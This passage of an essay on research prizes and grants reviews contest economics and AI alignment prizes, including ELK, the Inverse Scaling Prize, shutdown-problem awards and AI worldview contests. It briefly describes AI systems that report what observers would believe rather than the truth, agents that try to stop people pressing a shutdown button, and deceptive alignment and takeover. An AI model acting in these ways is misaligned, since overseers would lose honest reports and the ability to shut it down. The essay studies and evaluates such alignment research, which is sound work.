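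TopCoder, which hosted some of the experiments on entrants, also relies on reputation. Only about a third of its short algorithm contests between 2001 and 2007 offered cash, and its executives saw little difference in performance when they did. Programmers cared about their public ratings, which companies such as Google and Facebook used in hiring. Yet in the randomised experiment on the same website, a $1,000 prize raised effort by about nine hours per person. The length of the contests may explain the difference. The short contests lasted 75 minutes, so nobody could put in extra hours, whereas developers in the experiment had ten days. An essay contest is more like the experiment, so cash probably buys some extra work even from people who also want recognition.

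### Extra rivals and uncertain problems

The short contests also allowed a better test of how many people to let in. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used 9,661 of them, covering 645 problems. TopCoder divided several hundred entrants at a time into virtual rooms of up to 20, gave every room the same problems and scored the answers by computer. Rooms varied in size because entrants don't arrive in multiples of 20 and because some who signed up didn't appear. People in small and large rooms worked on the same problem at the same time, so the topic's popularity can't explain the difference between small and large rooms.

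Each extra rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The best score hardly changed, so discouragement and the extra chance of an excellent solution roughly cancelled out. The balance between these two effects depended on the problem. About half the problems each belonged to a single type, such as simple mathematics, and programmers knew a standard method for solving them. The others combined several types, and it was less obvious how to begin. For example, 338 people opened a problem of this kind about a basketball game, and only 47 solved it.

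| Kind of problem | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in best score per extra rival |
|---|---|---|
| Single type | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several types | −2.3 | +2.2 |

This supports Terwiesch and Xu's theory that open entry helps when the solution is hard to predict. However, the 2.2-point gain has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, based on the published standard errors, so extra rivals may have had no effect on the best answer to the harder problems. The evidence is stronger that rivals did less harm on these problems than on routine ones.

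The room sizes were not perfectly random either. When Boudreau and colleagues allowed for the average skill in each room, the estimated harm from an extra rival fell from 9.2 points to 5.1, so larger rooms must have had somewhat weaker entrants. In its early years, TopCoder had experimented with sorting people into rooms by rating. Other, unmeasured differences could account for some of the remaining effect. Because 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, an organiser can learn almost nothing from these results about the difference between 20 essays and 200.

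High scores also fell more than middling ones as rivals joined. This may still be compatible with the later finding by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti that the most skilled contestants improve when they face more rivals, because a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the contestant is highly skilled. Low scores also had less room to fall, because the scale stops at zero.

Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied how competition affects risk-taking in online logo design contests. Sponsors could rate designs while a contest was still running. Gross used image-comparison software to tell whether a designer had tried something new or only adjusted an earlier design. Designers with a high rating and no serious rival tended to submit variations on their highly rated design. When a rival also had a high rating, they were more likely to try something original. When they had many strong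 rivals, they tended to stop submitting.

Some competition therefore seems to encourage originality, but too much discourages people from continuing. The designers in Gross's study could see how they were doing, whereas essayists usually don't know whether they are ahead, so they can't tell whether to play safe or take a risk. An organiser who gave feedback on outlines might reproduce the effect Gross found, but entrants might then start writing to please the judges.

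### What happens after an award

Recognition prizes may influence later research. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines, matching each prizewinning topic with topics that had been growing similarly but had not won. In the five to ten years after the prize, the winning topics produced about 40% more papers than their matches and attracted 37% more newcomers. Growth was stronger when the prize came with money, rewarded recent work or was specific to a single discipline.

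Matching addresses the most obvious problem, that committees honour subjects already on the rise, but it doesn't account for what committee members know that publication records don't show. Members have usually heard about results a year or two from publication, and may vote for a topic because of them. The topic would then grow faster than its matches even if the prize had no effect, so 40% is best read as an upper estimate. The finding about money has a similar weakness, since prizes with more money also tend to be better known.

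A prizewinning topic can also gain researchers at the expense of other topics. For example, a prize for research on quantum materials might draw in a physicist who would otherwise have worked on superconductors. If superconductors are one of the comparison topics, a study that compares winning topics with similar ones can count this move twice, as a gain for the winner and a loss for the comparison topic.

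An award also affects the winner. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, with contenders of similar achievement who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the winners published less, partly because they began exploring unfamiliar subjects. The similar rates before the award make the comparison fairly convincing, though the groups are small and committees may be able to pick out people whose best work is already done.

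Publishing fewer papers does not necessarily make a medallist's work less valuable, since one who spends three years learning biology may do more good in that field than by proving another theorem. But success also frees people to leave the subject, which is a drawback for a funder who wants a particular question answered. Someone who wins a large prize for an essay on AI verification has no obligation to write another, whereas a grant at least specifies what the money is for.

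### What grants can buy

It is also hard to change what people work on with grants. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls for proposals on specific topics from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. He measured how close each scientist's earlier work was to a call's topic and how the money on offer affected who applied. Scientists mostly applied for topics close to their own, and it took a substantial amount of money to get them to change topic even slightly. The targeted calls also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

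The agency chose its own topics, perhaps because scientists were already interested in them, which would make scientists look more willing to change topic than they are. Correcting for this would only strengthen the study's main conclusion that getting them to change topic is expensive. The inventors of farm machinery seem to have been similar, since about four in five repeat entrants stayed in the category where they began. When inventors did switch, prizes were not clearly the reason. If scientists with laboratories and salaries need a lot of money to change topic, a $5,000 essay prize is unlikely to turn an economist into a specialist in AI governance, although it might pay for a weekend's work by an economist who was already curious.

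A funder's tolerance for failure may matter as much as the amount it pays. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists in the United States funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, with similarly accomplished ones who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI supports people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. The NIH mostly pays for defined projects over shorter periods. The HHMI scientists published about 40% more papers and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as one would expect of people taking more risks.

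HHMI tries to pick the best scientists in the country, so they might have outperformed others even without its support. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for earlier publications and other characteristics, but HHMI's reviewers could also judge people's ideas, which no dataset records. HHMI's scientists also got generous budgets and a prestigious title, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of tolerating failure. The lemonade experiment did isolate tolerance of failure and supports the same conclusion, though only in a game.

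None of these studies compared a prize with a grant for work on the same question, and they measured different outcomes. Brunt and colleagues counted patents, Jin and colleagues counted papers on a topic, and Azoulay and colleagues followed individual careers. HHMI paid for laboratories for years, while the Society paid mainly for a few days of trials. A funder therefore can't tell whether prizes or grants are better value from the findings that a medal raised patents by 12% and that HHMI scientists published 40% more.

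The records suggest that prizes and grants suit different stages of a project. In the successful prizes, someone other than the sponsor usually covered the cost of the work. Manufacturers paid for the reapers and expected to sell them, and wealthy backers paid for the spacecraft. Harrison had no comparable business to support him and needed progress payments. A researcher with a salary and some free time is in a position like the manufacturers', and a prize may be enough to get her to finish a paper. A researcher who would have to give up a job first would, like Harrison, need money during the work.

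### A small field with nothing to test

AI governance may have only a few hundred full-time researchers, and hardly any of their work leads to a product. This makes the evidence from farm machinery, in particular, less relevant. Medals helped manufacturers sell reapers because farmers trusted trials they could see. For the winner of an essay prize, the nearest equivalent to a sale is a job, and an employer can judge the essay by reading it. A prize may still help an unknown author by giving a busy employer a reason to read the essay.

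A new prize would also have to build its reputation without public trials. Withholding the award in a weak year worked for the Agricultural Society because anyone could see a sheaf-binder fail in a field. If three judges announce that no essay on pausing AI development deserves the money, entrants may suspect that the funder is stingy or that the judges disliked the conclusions.

The finding about uncertain problems is more likely to apply here. Questions about an intelligence explosion combine economics, computer science, law and international relations, and nobody has a standard method for answering them. They are therefore more like the basketball problem than the routine ones, and extra entrants should discourage the others less than simple models predict. But TopCoder's computer always identified the best solution, and a panel often won't, so the funder would get only part of the benefit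 of having more entrants.

Moving people between topics is a much bigger concern in a small field. If a prize on *r* drew away ten of the 50 or so verification specialists that IFP counted, and kept them for six months, verification would lose a tenth of its annual work, yet the prize would look successful if judged by the number of papers about *r*. Such losses can mostly be ignored in studies of large sciences, because they are spread over thousands of people. A contest aimed at outsiders would do less damage, but the evidence from Myers suggests that outsiders are expensive to move, and those who would move for less money are probably the ones whose work is already close to the prize topic.

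The field's small size also limits what researchers can learn from counting its papers. Suppose a topic normally produces 20 papers a year and a prize increases that by 15%, about as much as a gold medal did for patents. That is three extra papers, but chance alone would routinely move the count by four or five in either direction. Even if every prize topic had a perfectly matched comparison topic, a researcher would need about 40 such prizes to have a good chance of detecting the effect. An evaluator of a single AI prize would learn more by asking entrants what they would have done without it.

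A funder that plans several contests could still rotate topics as the Society did. It could publish a list of three questions, draw lots for the order and run one contest a year. The questions whose contests had not yet run would serve as a comparison group, and researchers would have time to prepare. Some researchers would hold their papers back until the year of the relevant contest, as some of the inventors may have done. The evaluator would therefore have to count papers over the whole cycle and compare the total with the total for similar questions that were never listed.

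## Prizes for technical alignment research, 2017 to 2023

Between 2017 and 2023, the organisers of four contests paid about $455,000 for research on aligning AI systems with what people intend. The contest questions were more technical than most questions about governing an intelligence explosion, but alignment was also a small field, and most entries were arguments or proposals. The organisers published the amounts they paid and some of their mistakes.

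| Contest | Entries | Top award advertised | Top award paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | About 100 in four rounds | At least $2,500, later at least $5,000 | $7,500 | $60,000 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | Up to $100,000 | $16,000 | About $66,000 |

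### Four rounds with fewer and fewer entries

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) launched the AI Alignment Prize with $5,000 from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. They wanted new ideas for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and they accepted technical, philosophical and strategic work as long as the author published it during the contest. The organisers judged entries subjectively, and Christiano had the final say.

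The first round drew more than 40 entries in two months. The organisers were so pleased that they tripled the prize money to $15,000, which they divided among six people (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*). First prize went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a post on the different ways a measure can fail when somebody optimises for it instead of the real goal. The second round drew 37 entries and paid $15,000 to five winners (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018, *Announcement*).

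In the third round only 12 people took part. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) paid $7,500 to Vanessa Kosoy for a research agenda and $2,500 to Alexander Turner for posts on keeping AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. They suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they gave entrants until the end of the year, and they limited each person to one entry. Ten entries came in. The organisers awarded four prizes worth $20,000 and closed the contest in January 2019. (The LessWrong page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* puts the total for all rounds at $50,000, but its own figures add up to $60,000.)

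In their closing post, *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but wasn't worth continuing in the same form because participation was falling. In the comments, Slepnev said he had suggested cancelling it, mainly because working on a project that didn't grow wasn't fun. He thought that novelty had attracted people to the early rounds and that ten times the money might have brought them back, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries.

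One reader objected that the decline should have stopped by itself, since fewer entries give each entrant a better chance of winning. Tullock's model predicts the same. Slepnev replied that people entered more for prestige than for money, and that a contest with fewer entries has less prestige. The data fits Slepnev's explanation better, since entries fell even as the average payout per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. But there were only four rounds, and the one-entry limit probably accounts for some of the final drop.

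Readers had other explanations. Some felt they couldn't compete with professional researchers who already had funding. One had stopped paying attention because the prize seemed to reward people who would have done the work anyway. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, but one who later looked for the post couldn't find it.

The comments also support the evidence from farm machinery prizes that entrants care about more than cash. Tom Everitt, who shared first prize in the second round, wrote that the recognition mattered more to him than the money. Another commenter had started working on alignment because the prize seemed to show that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs.

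### Proposals that survive the known objections

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the standard example, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A robber might steal it and tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears to be there. The system may know about the theft, but if people train it by rewarding answers that look right to them, it could learn to say whatever someone watching the cameras would believe.

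The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set more definite rules than the earlier prize. The center (ARC), a research nonprofit, had published a list of situations in which every training method it could think of would fail. It offered $5,000 for any method that handled all of them, and $50,000 for one that ARC hadn't considered and that looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could therefore win by making ARC find a new objection, even if they didn't solve the problem. If ARC posted that objection during the contest, later entrants had to answer it too.

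For example, one group of proposals suggested that a developer could penalise any system whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. Suppose a robber hides each theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, a little faster every time, until the screen goes up between two frames of video. The last two attempts are almost identical, so an honest system describes them in almost the same way. A system that repeats what a viewer would believe suddenly changes its answer, because the viewer no longer sees the screen go up.

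ARC objected that the developer would have to measure the change inside the AI system, which might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would reverse its meaning with only a tiny change to what the system stores, so the honest system's answers would also change abruptly.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists $70,000 in awards to eight people for entries received by mid-January 2022. ARC would have paid another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he sat on its board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody had won the $50,000 prize.

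The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained ideas or objections new to it. Most, however, explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. This overlap is a problem for contest models that treat every extra entry as an independent draw, since 197 people who mostly had the same dozen or so ideas would give the funder much less variety than 197 independent entries. ARC's own report, which included worked examples of possible strategies, may have led entrants to similar ideas. Still, a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and someone who independently reaches an idea ARC has already had has probably made good progress toward that.

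The judges had to use their discretion even though they had a list of objections to test against. One group of proposals failed because of objections that had the same structure as published ones but were technically different, so it was unclear whether those proposals had earned prizes. ARC said that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct mistakes. One entrant with an honourable mention argued that ARC's objection didn't apply to his method. ARC's representative acknowledged misremembering the proposal in an earlier answer and said he might have misunderstood it.

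After the contest, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out solving ELK with a simple trick, and he put the chance of a full solution at about one in three. ARC later published a paper on a mathematical problem that it called central to its approach to ELK. ARC clearly still thought ELK was worth working on, but that isn't evidence that the contest entries helped to solve it.

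### Tests on models that entrants couldn't see

Language models usually get better at tasks as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, asked for tasks at which larger models do worse. In *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)*, the organisers said they thought such tasks were often a sign of an alignment failure. One winning entry told models to write a quotation ending in "heavy", then gave them "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish with the usual "fonder".

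Part of the criterion could be checked. According to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), entrants had to submit at least 300 examples, show results on the GPT-3 models and explain why the task mattered. The organisers then ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one company's models. They also paid people to answer samples from the winning tasks to catch wrong answer keys, because if the right and wrong answers were swapped, better models would seem to do worse on almost any task. People agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

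The pool of $250,000 consisted of a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and nothing else. In their results post, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, they said that they hadn't found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would justify the grand prize. (The paper counts 99 submissions, 50 of them in the first round. The post has "over 80 unique submissions", and the post on the first round has 43. The paper may include duplicates.)

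Outsiders could check the winning data because it was public. One reader noticed that the correct answer to every question in a logic task seemed to be "yes", so a model could fail by developing a habit of answering "no". Another found that a newer model no longer failed a task about malicious instructions if the last input began with a lower-case letter. Readers have far fewer ways to find such faults in an essay on AI policy.

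A task could also pass every check in the contest and still mislead people about future models. When Google researchers tried the tasks on a larger model family, performance on several fell at first and then recovered as the models grew. McKenzie and colleagues took this as a warning that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold for larger ones. Estimates of *r*, the returns to software research, run the same risk when researchers extend them to an intelligence explosion.

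The test also didn't measure a task's importance, which the organisers cared about most. One winning task showed that larger models were worse at rounding numbers to a given number of significant figures, which isn't obviously dangerous. Anyone could check whether performance fell with size, but reviewers had to decide whether a task was important enough to win $20,000 or $100,000.

### Essays on goals and shutdown

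AI Alignment Awards ran two contests at once. One was about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right even when the coin is on the left. The other was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI system that lets people turn it off.

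Entrants wrote up to 500 words and could attach longer material. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal would help, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for describing the proposal's limitations. The organisers said their main audience was people who had never done alignment research.

AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and in July 2023 announced seven main prizes worth $61,000, along with honourable mentions of $1,000. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralisation. The judge John Wentworth wrote that the proposal itself "isn't particularly promising", but praised Ruthenis's grasp of a part of the problem that few people understand. The award makes sense if the aim is to find talented people, but a funder that wanted a usable answer would have paid $11,000 without getting one.

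The two largest awards for the shutdown problem went to entries with proofs. Elliott Thornley won $16,000 for two theorems and a proposed solution. Roughly, he proved that under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try either to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button or to make them press it. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that such an agent can't have two seemingly desirable properties at once unless its preferences are circular. Judges can check a proof even if they can't say how much it will matter, so a contest may attract some verifiable work even if its judging criterion isn't verifiable.

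The choice of judges drew complaints before anyone had won. A machine learning researcher found that the four judges had one first-author paper at a top conference between them, and thought that most of his laboratory would conclude from the contest that alignment researchers knew little about machine learning. Samuel Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and an insular panel would look suspicious to established researchers, even if the judging was fair. He thought that his own contest partly avoided this by using a partly measurable standard and a broader panel. The organisers of the criticised contest replied that they would also prefer precise criteria, but that nobody had defined the problems well enough to write any.

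Experts disagreed about whether the shutdown question was still open. One AI safety researcher who had worked on it extensively said he considered the technical side mostly solved, citing papers with mathematical proofs, some of them his own. He thought the hard part was getting people who deploy AI to use the solutions. A prize panel that shared his view might have had little interest in more theorems.

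### Top prizes that nobody won

Like ARC and the Inverse Scaling Prize, the Alignment Awards never paid out its top advertised sum. An organiser can promise $100,000 at little expected cost if no entry is likely to earn it. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, lists grants of $49,500 for the Inverse Scaling Prize and $75,000 for the Alignment Awards, though it might have paid more for an outstanding entry.

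Withholding awards seems to have helped the Royal Agricultural Society's reputation, but none of these three contests ran long enough to show whether unpaid top prizes discourage people from entering. The Alignment Awards was at least open about the issue, announcing that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. The AI Alignment Prize paid three times the small amount it had promised, but after one more good round the number of entries still fell sharply.

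### What became of the winners

Several winners of the AI Alignment Prize said what they would have done without it. Garrabrant's post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and he thought he probably wouldn't have finished it. He said writing it also got him started on publishing other posts. Kosoy said she would probably have written her research agenda much later or not at all, because she didn't like to publish anything without substantial theorems. Both already worked on alignment at MIRI, so the prize seems to have changed what they wrote up more than what they worked on. This matches the historical evidence that prizes work best when someone else is already paying for the research.

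Turner's case is less favourable to prizes, because he already had two other reasons to develop his winning idea. He developed it in his spare time while studying, for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and extended it for a statistics course. He then became an intern at CHAI and, as CHAI (2019) reported, was one of the winners of the final round with a paper on limiting an AI system's impact. Someone who looked only at his record would see a student who won a small prize and went on to do better work, and might give the prize too much credit.

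By March 2018, Garrabrant and a collaborator had turned his post into a formal paper. They left out the points specific to AI, partly because they couldn't agree on them. Garrabrant later won money in two of the three remaining rounds.

The Inverse Scaling Prize is the easiest to trace in the academic literature. The organisers made the winning entrants co-authors of their 2023 paper, *Inverse Scaling*, which was a poster at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Daniel Eth, who received an honourable mention for an entry on the shutdown problem, co-wrote Forethought's 2025 analysis of *r*. That analysis is unrelated to shutdown, and there is little reason to credit it to a $1,000 award.

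These histories don't show that the prizes changed what the winners did. Judges pick people who already do good work, and such people tend to go on doing it. A fair test would compare winners with entrants who narrowly lost, but none of these organisers appears to have tracked those entrants. The winners' own accounts are better evidence, but only a few winners gave them, and they were speaking in front of the funder. Garrabrant gave his while the next round was open, and he entered that round. One reader said he had thought of writing more for the prize money but hadn't, and such cases are seldom recorded.

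Prizes also went to work that would probably have been done anyway. In the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, a reader complained about the award to a 67-page paper by Everitt and Marcus Hutter that was already under way. The Alignment Awards gave $6,000 to a team that had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other models. Ethan Perez, a member of the team, had helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize and advised the Alignment Awards, so the money went to his three co-authors.

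Christiano defended paying for such work. He wanted good alignment research to have reliable funding, and didn't mind if some of it would have happened anyway. He argued that a rule against rewarding research that would have happened anyway would push every winner to claim that the prize had made the difference, so nobody could tell when it had.

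## Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Christiano paid for alignment research that he thought was good. In 2022 and 2023, two much larger funders offered money more narrowly, for work that changed their own beliefs about AI. Each published its credences on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, then invited anyone to show that those credences were wrong. Judges can apply this criterion to an essay on a strategic question even if they don't know whether the essay is right, because they can say whether it changed their minds.

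### The Future Fund's offer

The Future Fund was a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On 23 September 2022 it announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI, with a deadline three months later. It said that it might waste hundreds of millions of dollars if its assumptions were wrong, and that it also wanted a bold test of prizes as a form of philanthropy.

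Its questions concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fund counted as AGI anything that would transform the world as much as AI systems able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The credences were those of Nick Beckstead, who led the fund and described them as betting odds he would consider fair.

| Claim | Beckstead's credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
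|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

(An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential.)

The fund also offered smaller awards for work that crossed no threshold. These included $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position. It also promised $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to at least three more, so it would have paid at least $195,000 even if Beckstead's credences had not changed.

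Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. The fund therefore planned a second jury of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, selected by the company Good Judgment. If this jury thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. The fund acknowledged that superforecasters have proved themselves only on shorter-term questions, but it considered them a smart and impartial lay jury.

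FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, about seven weeks into the contest. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. People who had already spent weeks on an entry had run the risk that the funder wouldn't have the money, which contest models leave out. A funder can remove that risk by handing the prize pool to a trustee before announcing the contest. Because of the collapse, nobody knows what a $1.5 million prize for an argument would have produced.

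### Paying for large shifts

Suppose the fund starts at 15% and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that some entry will raise its credence to 35%. Today's credence has to equal the average of the credences it expects to have afterwards, because otherwise it should change its mind now. If *x* is its credence when no such entry arrives, then

0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × *x* = 15%

and *x* is about 12.8%. If nobody claims the prize, the fund should become slightly less worried than it was before.

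One reader feared that the fund would treat an unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that it had been right all along. Under the equation, an unclaimed prize should change the fund's credence only slightly. In the example, the credence falls by about two points. If the contest attracts so few good critics that the chance of a shift is one in fifty, the credence falls by less than half a point, to 14.6%. The lower threshold has the opposite effect, because the credence should rise if no entry brings it down that far. With a 25% chance of an entry that lowers the credence to 7% and a 10% chance of one that raises it to 35%, the two effects cancel exactly, and a contest without a winner leaves the fund at 15%.

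So a funder that reasons consistently can expect a prize to change its beliefs, but not in a particular direction. Whether its beliefs move towards the truth depends on what the entries contain, and the thresholds give entrants a bad incentive in what they write.

A researcher might have two findings about the risk of catastrophe, one that would multiply the fund's odds by four and one that would divide them by four. If she presents both, the fund's estimate stays at 15% and she gets none of the large awards. If she leaves out the reassuring finding, the estimate rises to 41%, and if she leaves out the worrying one, it falls to 4%. Either omission would earn her $500,000 and leave the fund less well informed. A careful fund would discount one-sided essays, but it would then also discount essays by researchers whose evidence really did point one way. This is the problem Holmström and Milgrom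 described, with persuasion as the task the judges can measure.

The thresholds were also easier to reach by lowering the fund's credence than by raising it. Raising a credence from 15% to 75% takes evidence that is 17 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Lowering it from 15% to 3% takes evidence that is only about six times as likely if the catastrophe isn't coming as if it is. Both shifts paid $1.5 million, so an entrant who cared only about the money would have done better to argue that the fund was too worried.

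Several readers saw such problems when the contest opened. One suggested paying a fixed sum for every doubling or halving of the odds. Entrants would then earn something for each piece of evidence, even when the pieces pointed in opposite directions. Two people who each moved the fund halfway to a threshold would also be paid without relying on the judges' discretion. However, such a rule might pay people to argue the fund's odds up and then back down. Another reader admitted that the money could bias his thinking and planned to work out his beliefs before looking at the thresholds.

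Beckstead defended the rule by saying that large shifts would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. Another reader gave a mathematical argument for it. Suppose a funder divides its money between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI, and returns diminish in a way that makes the best split match its credences. If its credence in early AGI rises from 50% to 51%, it moves 1% of its budget, and that money does about 1% more good than before. If the credence rises to 60% instead, it moves 10%, and that money does roughly 10% more good. A shift ten times as large is therefore worth about a hundred times as much.

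The argument supports payments that rise steeply with the size of the shift, but it doesn't require a threshold. If a 20-point shift earned $500,000, the same reasoning would give $125,000 for ten points and $5,000 for two. Beckstead's point about recognition is the better defence of a threshold. Someone whose credence is a blend of several intuitions probably can't tell whether an essay or a gloomier mood moved it from 15% to 17%.

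### What the thresholds left out

Beckstead also asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. Several said they didn't know which considerations his credences were based on, so they couldn't tell what would change his mind. He had described his estimate for 2043 as a mixture of intuitive models, which gave critics few specific claims to dispute.

One reader pointed to outside experts' reviews of two Tom Davidson reports that Beckstead had cited. Two of the three academic economists who reviewed the report on explosive growth thought such growth very unlikely, and one of them, Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance at about zero. The reader asked why another economist should spend weeks on an essay if those reviews hadn't changed the fund's mind. Davidson replied that he had answered each review and that the reviewers had been more positive overall than the quotations suggested. Even if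 so, an economist deciding whether to enter would want to know why the objections hadn't persuaded the fund.

Entrants could exploit the wording of the claims. One reader threatened to argue that a nuclear war before 2070 was fairly likely, that armies would by then rely on AGI for intelligence or weapons control, and that AGI would therefore be among the causes of the catastrophe. The argument might have raised the probability of the claim as written, even though it had no bearing on the risk of losing control of AI.

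The fund had said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but someone who showed this would not necessarily have won a large prize. For example, an entry showing that alignment research costs ten times as much as the fund assumed could matter as much to its budget as a tenfold fall in the risk, but it would not change the credences in the table. A reader who worked on AI governance made a similar complaint about that field, saying that people with experience of arms-control negotiations had useful ideas about what to do and that a contest about probabilities wouldn't elicit them. Beckstead answered that the fund had chosen something it could explain and judge cleanly for a first experiment.

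### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy filing, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) promised a replacement so that work already done wouldn't go to waste. Open Philanthropy (2023) opened the contest in March, offering $225,000 for six essays and accepting anything published since the day of the Future Fund's announcement. It asked for the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070.

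A panel of the funder's employees judged the essays. The funder kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one person's beliefs, but published the range of their credences. These ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the mark, and clarifying the concepts behind those beliefs for 33%.

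The rules set no thresholds, so judges could reward contributions that the Future Fund's largest prizes would have missed. A convincing case for a 25% risk of catastrophe might bring one judge down from 50% and another up from 5%. The panel's average would barely change, although both judges would have learned a lot. Essays could also earn credit for changing the shape of a judge's distribution or for showing what research to do next. But an essay that confirmed what a judge already thought would score poorly on the larger criterion, even if it was accurate.

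The funder offering six fixed prizes also had to pay the full amount even if no essay changed anyone's mind very much. If the Future Fund had received the same entries and judged that none crossed a threshold, it would have owed at least $195,000, and the two contests would have cost nearly the same.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had run a contest with a different payment rule the year before. *Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes* (Gertler and Smith, 2022) asked mainly which new causes it should consider funding. The contest offered one prize of $25,000, three of $15,000, twenty honourable mentions of $500, and $200 to each of the first 200 people who entered in good faith and won nothing else. If 200 people qualified, a third of the $120,000 total would go to entrants who hadn't won. The small payments covered only an hour or two of a professional's time, but they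 reduced the risk of entering for someone unsure whether an idea was good enough. The organisers also wanted to find future colleagues, and invited the four main winners to present their work in San Francisco.

Entrants didn't have to overturn a belief the funder already held, and a proposal for a new cause could win without anyone admitting a mistake. The organisers also promised to publish every entry. A reader of the Future Fund's announcement said that about half the winners had attracted almost no attention on the forum where the entries appeared, and that forecasters hadn't expected them to win. The Future Fund, by contrast, said it wouldn't read everything and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good work, so it would probably have missed some winners like these.

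### The winners and the funder's caveats

The AI contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) named six winners that September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records the full $225,000 as an award made in August.

The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who argued that interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting advanced AI soon, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in the abilities of AI systems. David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 each. Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real goals during training, below 1% by default. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of an AI takeover from the frequency of comparable events. The third prizes of $25,000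 went to Michael Cohen, for an essay on why systems that imitate people are probably safe, and Alex Bates, for an analysis of how uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe affects the overall risk.

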